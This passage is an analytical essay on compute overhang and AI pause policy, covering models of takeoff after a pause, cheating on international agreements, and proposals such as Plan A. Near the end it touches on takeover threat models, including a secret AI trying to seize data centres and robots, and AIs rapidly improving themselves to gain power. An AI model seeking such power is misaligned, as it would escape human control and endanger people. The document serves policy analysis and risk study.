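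Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, biologists halted all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them the following year under strict guidelines. A ban also scares off investors and skilled workers, who may not come back. Heninger expected chips to improve more slowly if their makers lost a major market, as the LessWrong post also predicted.

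The search is weaker evidence than one might expect from several hundred graphs, because very few of them cover a technology whose ban was later lifted in full. Prohibition is one such case, but the necessary data are missing. The rules on nuclear power are still in force, so that case shows only what people expect to happen.

A reader of the post objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause. The land speed record fits this objection, because racing cars are almost none of the market for jet engines, and the engines improved regardless of what happened to racing. AI is a large part of the market for the chips it uses, so a ban on all AI would slow their development. A cap on training alone would leave much of that market in place, which makes it more like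 the land speed record, the one case where Heninger found some catch-up.

### Compute growth during an international agreement

How much unused compute builds up depends on how long a pause lasts. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up. An agreement between the two countries could last for years or even decades. The group uses "dry tinder" to mean resources such as unused compute, and so much of it might build up in that time that a very fast takeoff would follow if the agreement collapsed.

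The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this worry, using several inputs from the AI Futures Project. It covers the takeoff from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, with or without a pause. Research speed grows with the square root of the compute used for research, so it doubles every year at a given level of AI. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten over the whole takeoff.

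Suppose everyone stops research on more capable AI just as the takeoff begins, and then restarts at full speed. If the pause lasts *P* months, research after it starts out 2^(*P*/12) times as fast, and Gan's equations imply a remaining takeoff of

$$12\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2^{1.5}-1}{2^{P/12}}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

| Length of the pause | Takeoff after the restart | Month in which the takeoff ends | Delay compared with no pause |
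|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 months | 18 | none |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 | 21.6 months |

The three-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by almost two years and shortens the takeoff itself from a year and a half to less than four months. This is close to Stein-Perlman's second model, in which the takeoff would end as soon as the pause did.

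The result depends on compute growing 64-fold during those three years while research on AI capabilities stops. If compute grew half as fast during the pause and at its old rate afterwards, the takeoff would last 8.6 months. If it didn't grow during the pause, the takeoff would last the full 18 months, as in Stein-Perlman's first model. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, and so leaves out the LessWrong post's main objection, but acknowledges that a slowdown could change how much companies invest.

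Developers don't have to use all their extra compute for speed. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan calculates that a developer restarting after a year could repeat its original pace with one eighth of its compute instead of half. If it goes back to using half, it spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. In the model, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe by almost five percentage points for a 12-month pause at the start, even if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime. But Gan assumes that a step in capability is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly. If moving quickly makes the step more dangerous, catching up could raise the risk.

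Compute growth also makes it easier to cheat on a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the weaker of two countries starts six months behind, and at first it makes 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If it secretly resumes development at the start of a joint pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The visible gap is the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as much time to discover the secret project and respond.

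Gan then asks how long an agreement could hold. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side fails to answer. Inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, so it stays hidden for *w* months with probability $e^{-mw}$. If they find it in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in a race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

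$$2.5 \;\ge\; 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) + 3.2\,e^{-mw}, \quad\text{or}\quad mw \ge 0.383.$$

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m* on the same scale. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, about 0.056. At that rate the inspectors need at least 6.9 months. The weaker country's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on neither government would voluntarily accept enough monitoring.

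The date of month 18.9 is very sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't hold even at the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. If a rival has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months at the very beginning, which is already too fast for the agreement to hold. Gan says that the values behind the payoffs are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

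The leader can still complete the takeoff first after the weaker country overtakes its frozen level. It does so in month 39.6, even if the weaker country cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years. At the same capability and date, the weaker country's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and once it is ahead it has nobody to learn from. Its secret advance is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead before the leader completes the takeoff.

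## Does the overhang argument justify building AI quickly?

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg worried about a late, sudden takeoff. Most societies would be unprepared, researchers would have little time to make the AIs safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt developers to cut corners. If such a takeoff looked likely, he wrote, people should try to start the transition sooner, while hardware was still scarce. They could work on removing the software obstacles to AI and on brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a copy on a computer. Emulation depends more on hardware than on new ideas about intelligence, and more work on scanning would speed it up. But if the neuroscience stalled while chips improved, the first emulations would also arrive with a hardware overhang.

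Altman applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's work in a blog post of February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought that short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and they would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". The overhang argument has three premises:

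1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.
2. Takeoff is slower when there is less spare compute.
3. Building AGI sooner leaves less spare compute.

Few people in the debate dispute the first premise. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can study it and fix what goes wrong before they build the next one, and everyone else has time to adapt. Altman added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. His point is the best reason to keep building, since nobody can test a safety method on a model that doesn't exist. But it is a stronger reason to build in small steps than to start early. Researchers could learn as much from a series of models that started five years later, as long as the steps between models were no bigger.

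In the same post, Altman also wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important.

The third premise is the weakest, because the size of the overhang depends on how far hardware gets ahead of software, not on the date of AGI. A LessWrong commenter imagined everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years. AGI would arrive 20 years later, but takeoff would be no faster, since chips would not have improved. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight instead, AGI might arrive tomorrow and takeoff would be extremely fast. Hurrying therefore shrinks the overhang only if it speeds up software more than chips.

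In 2023 there was also a large overhang for training AI. Developers could still afford much bigger training runs than GPT-4's, so an AGI built that year would have had plenty of room to scale up.

### A pause that leaves out chips

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) makes a detailed case against a pause, partly on the grounds of hardware overhang. Most pause proposals restrict AI software but not chips, because chips have so many other uses. The price-performance of GPUs doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would increase 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year pause. Existing models would improve too, since cheaper hardware would let them try more ideas and check their own work. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately.

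A 16-fold gain is only about a quarter of the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Belrose also argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely without a pause, because returns to extra compute diminish sharply, and the same diminishing returns would soften a jump after a pause. The much larger jumps cited in the debate, such as the 32,000-fold one, also include gains from better algorithms and higher spending.

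Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose objects that the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than normal. This is easy to quantify. If a phase-out of *N* years follows a pause of *P* years and ends back on the old trend, it has to fit *P* + *N* years of hardware progress into *N* years. The doubling time during the phase-out is therefore

$$2.5 \times \frac{N}{P+N}\ \text{years}.$$

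| Phase-out after a ten-year pause | Usable hardware doubles every |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 months |
| 10 years | 15 months |
| 20 years | 20 months |
| no pause | 30 months |

Even the five-year phase-out is slower than the recent growth of the largest training runs, which have doubled about every five months, mostly because of higher spending. Companies would probably raise their spending during a phase-out as well, unless the cap covered total compute.

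The cap doesn't have to return to the old trend. If it rises at the normal rate after the pause, AI stays ten years behind that trend and there is no jump. But developers would always be able to train models with 16 times as much compute as the law allowed, so they would still be tempted to cheat. Belrose doubts that governments would follow a careful schedule, and expects the end of a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

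Belrose's other main worry is that safety research would stagnate if researchers could not test their ideas on models stronger than GPT-4. The essay compares this to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study and produced theories that turned out to be of little use. The comparison was already weak in 2023, since researchers in a pause would have had GPT-4 to study. It is weaker now that researchers have much stronger models, which can also do some of the research. A pause could still hold back work on problems that appear only in models stronger than the pause allows.

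In a comment under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a supporter of international limits agreed that pausing temporarily and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but disputed that a pause has to end that way. A pause might also never end. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists a compute overhang among the foreseeable drawbacks of a brief pause, but argues that there is a considerable chance a pause would become an indefinite ban. Such a ban would be harmful for other reasons, but it would not lead to a sudden jump in AI progress unless somebody broke it or governments lifted it.

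### Building more chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, Garrison Lovely (2024) pointed out that this would increase the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier. Even one percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

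In the earlier toy calculation, a company can run 32 copies after a ten-year wait for the software. If it finishes two years sooner, it can run only 16, which fits Altman's argument. But if it also doubles the number of chips, it can run 32 again, and everyone has had two years less to prepare.

One commenter who defended Altman against Lovely argued that new chips would go straight into AI data centres, where developers would see problems as they scaled up. The chips also suit today's models and might not run a very different kind of AI. On this view, the danger comes from cheap, general-purpose chips piling up while nobody works on AI. Another defender thought that if weaker AI were already in use everywhere, the first AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power.

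These replies make an overhang of idle chips less likely, but a busy chip can still switch to running a better model. Specialised chips would limit an overhang only if the next breakthrough needed quite different hardware, and the factories that make them could also make more flexible ones. Someone who thinks a chip shortage keeps takeoff slow has little reason to relieve that shortage as fast as possible.

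OpenAI later expanded its supply of compute anyway, with deals in 2025 worth up to $1.5 trillion. The 2023 argument could still be right even if OpenAI ignored it, but it cannot justify those purchases, because its premise is that spare compute is dangerous.

AI development itself drives the expansion of compute, and companies are even restarting nuclear power plants to supply it, so a pause would also slow the growth of the overhang. A LessWrong user who made this argument added that an overhang is a side effect of a pause. Anyone who thinks this side effect outweighs the benefit of the extra time should have to show that for a specific proposal.

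One commenter tried to describe such a case. Governments might pause AI development only after AI had destroyed a great many jobs and was close to automating AI research. A small improvement in algorithms could then make the pause fail. The reply was that the pause would have to be long enough for compute and algorithms to build up but too short for useful safety work, which seemed unlikely.

In a 2026 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent. Suppose that a three-year pause lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point a year, and that safe superintelligence would have removed the other risks. The pause then lowers AI risk by three points but leaves people exposed to 0.3 points of other risk, so the catch-up afterwards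 would have to add about 2.7 points to cancel the benefit. Belrose expects the harm from an overhang to exceed the benefit of the extra research, but doesn't put a number on either.

### When small steps are still too fast

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dispute the second premise. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that scarce hardware would not keep takeoff slow. They think intelligence probably has thresholds at which a modest gain can have enormous consequences. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual but still too fast for other animals to adapt.

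Even an AI that at first needed a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. There could then soon be a thousand AIs smarter than people and thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is plenty of room for such improvements, because a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb while a modern data centre uses as much as a small city. That comparison suggests how far efficiency could improve, but is little guide to how quickly an AI could improve it. Under Davidson and Houlden's estimates for a software explosion, the acceleration could be sharp or fairly modest.

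They also note that the chips used to train an AGI become free when training ends. Building AGI sooner would at most reduce the number of copies of it that those chips could run.

Their last objection is that building stronger AIs as early as possible does nothing to solve alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably pursue what their designers want. Soares thinks much of the necessary research has to happen one step after another, so it takes time however many people work on it. That would make every year of delay valuable, even if it creates some overhang. Altman and Belrose think researchers learn mainly by working with stronger models, in which case a delay without better models would help much less.

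Both views can be partly true, since studying a new model also takes time. That favours building the next model only once researchers have learned enough from the last one. The overhang argument is a reason not to let unused improvements build up between models, but it does not justify building new models as quickly as possible.

### Slowing down without a jump

The most direct way to prevent an overhang is to limit chips along with training runs. A pause could stop companies from building more hardware suited to large training runs and from researching more efficient algorithms. According to Whitfill and colleagues, slower growth in compute would by itself slow algorithmic progress. These limits would hurt some of the world's most valuable companies, along with their investors and employees, and would hold back useful AI that poses little danger.

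Carlsmith lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would not have adapted to the progress that had built up. He prefers a series of stages to a single pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, and regulators would keep weighing the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks.

He thinks algorithms will limit how long this can last. Ho and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stands still, a rival with a tenth of its compute catches up in

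$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27\ \text{months},$$

and a rival with a hundredth of it in about 53. Regulators could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. But governments would find it hard to detect secret algorithm research in another country without very intrusive surveillance. Carlsmith therefore expects limits on compute to work for at least a few years, but doubts that they would hold for decades. He is also concerned that enforcement could concentrate power, and that approving new models internationally could force rivals to share their secrets.

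Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) starts from the idea that some periods are much more useful for preparation than others. The best time to study a dangerous capability may be just before AI acquires it, when models are close enough to having it that studying them is informative. Calero calls this period a critical window. A six-month pause well before the window only postpones it. If the overhang from the pause is still speeding up progress when AI reaches the window, developers will spend less time in it than they would have without a pause.

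A slowdown should therefore begin before the window and last until AI is through it. Calero would combine three limits:

- a cap on all the compute a company uses for AI research and development in a year, which can rise over time;
- a tax that increases as the company approaches that cap;
- a separate cap on any single training run.

The cap's breadth matters because final training runs account for only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one developer in one year. The rest goes on experiments and other work that improves the algorithms. Because the cap can rise, developers can use some of the overhang as it forms. The tax allows this automatically, since companies will pay more for compute as it becomes more useful to them, but this also makes the tax less effective at slowing development.

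A large overhang makes these limits harder to enforce, as it does any cap. Calero expects research compute to be harder to monitor than a single big training run, since companies spread it over many experiments and could label some of it as inference. Caps on individual companies would mostly restrict the leading companies and let their competitors catch up. But a slowdown of five years or so might reduce demand for chips enough to slow the overhang's growth.

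The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) says it would delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Under the plan, the United States and China would locate about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them, along with all new ones, to data centres that both countries can inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment.

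Plan A accepts the overhang. It allows companies to build a great many data centres while governments slow research on algorithms. Chips and algorithms still improve, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, neither country can be sure that the other isn't doing so in secret. According to Alexander, this is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project could use the hidden 1.5 percent of chips to reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years, which sets a similar deadline.

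Some readers would rather restrict the chips. In the discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one commenter proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories, many existing GPUs and the machines that print the finest circuits. The commenter argued that if the agreement collapsed, there would be no sudden race, because developers would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. The commenter also argued that factories are easier to control than ideas, and doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. The commenter expected the proposal to cause a stock market crash, but thought that even Plan A would cause a crash 30 to 50 percent as large.

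One of the plan's creators replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but was concerned that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would matter much more in a world that had destroyed most of its chips than under Plan A, where the legal projects would be far ahead of it. The commenter answered that a secret AI would also be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could try to take over the data centres and robots that everyone else had built.

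Inspecting the data centres would be fairly cheap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial hardware cost at less than $10 billion and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent. Political agreement is much harder to get. The plan's creators think something like it has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.
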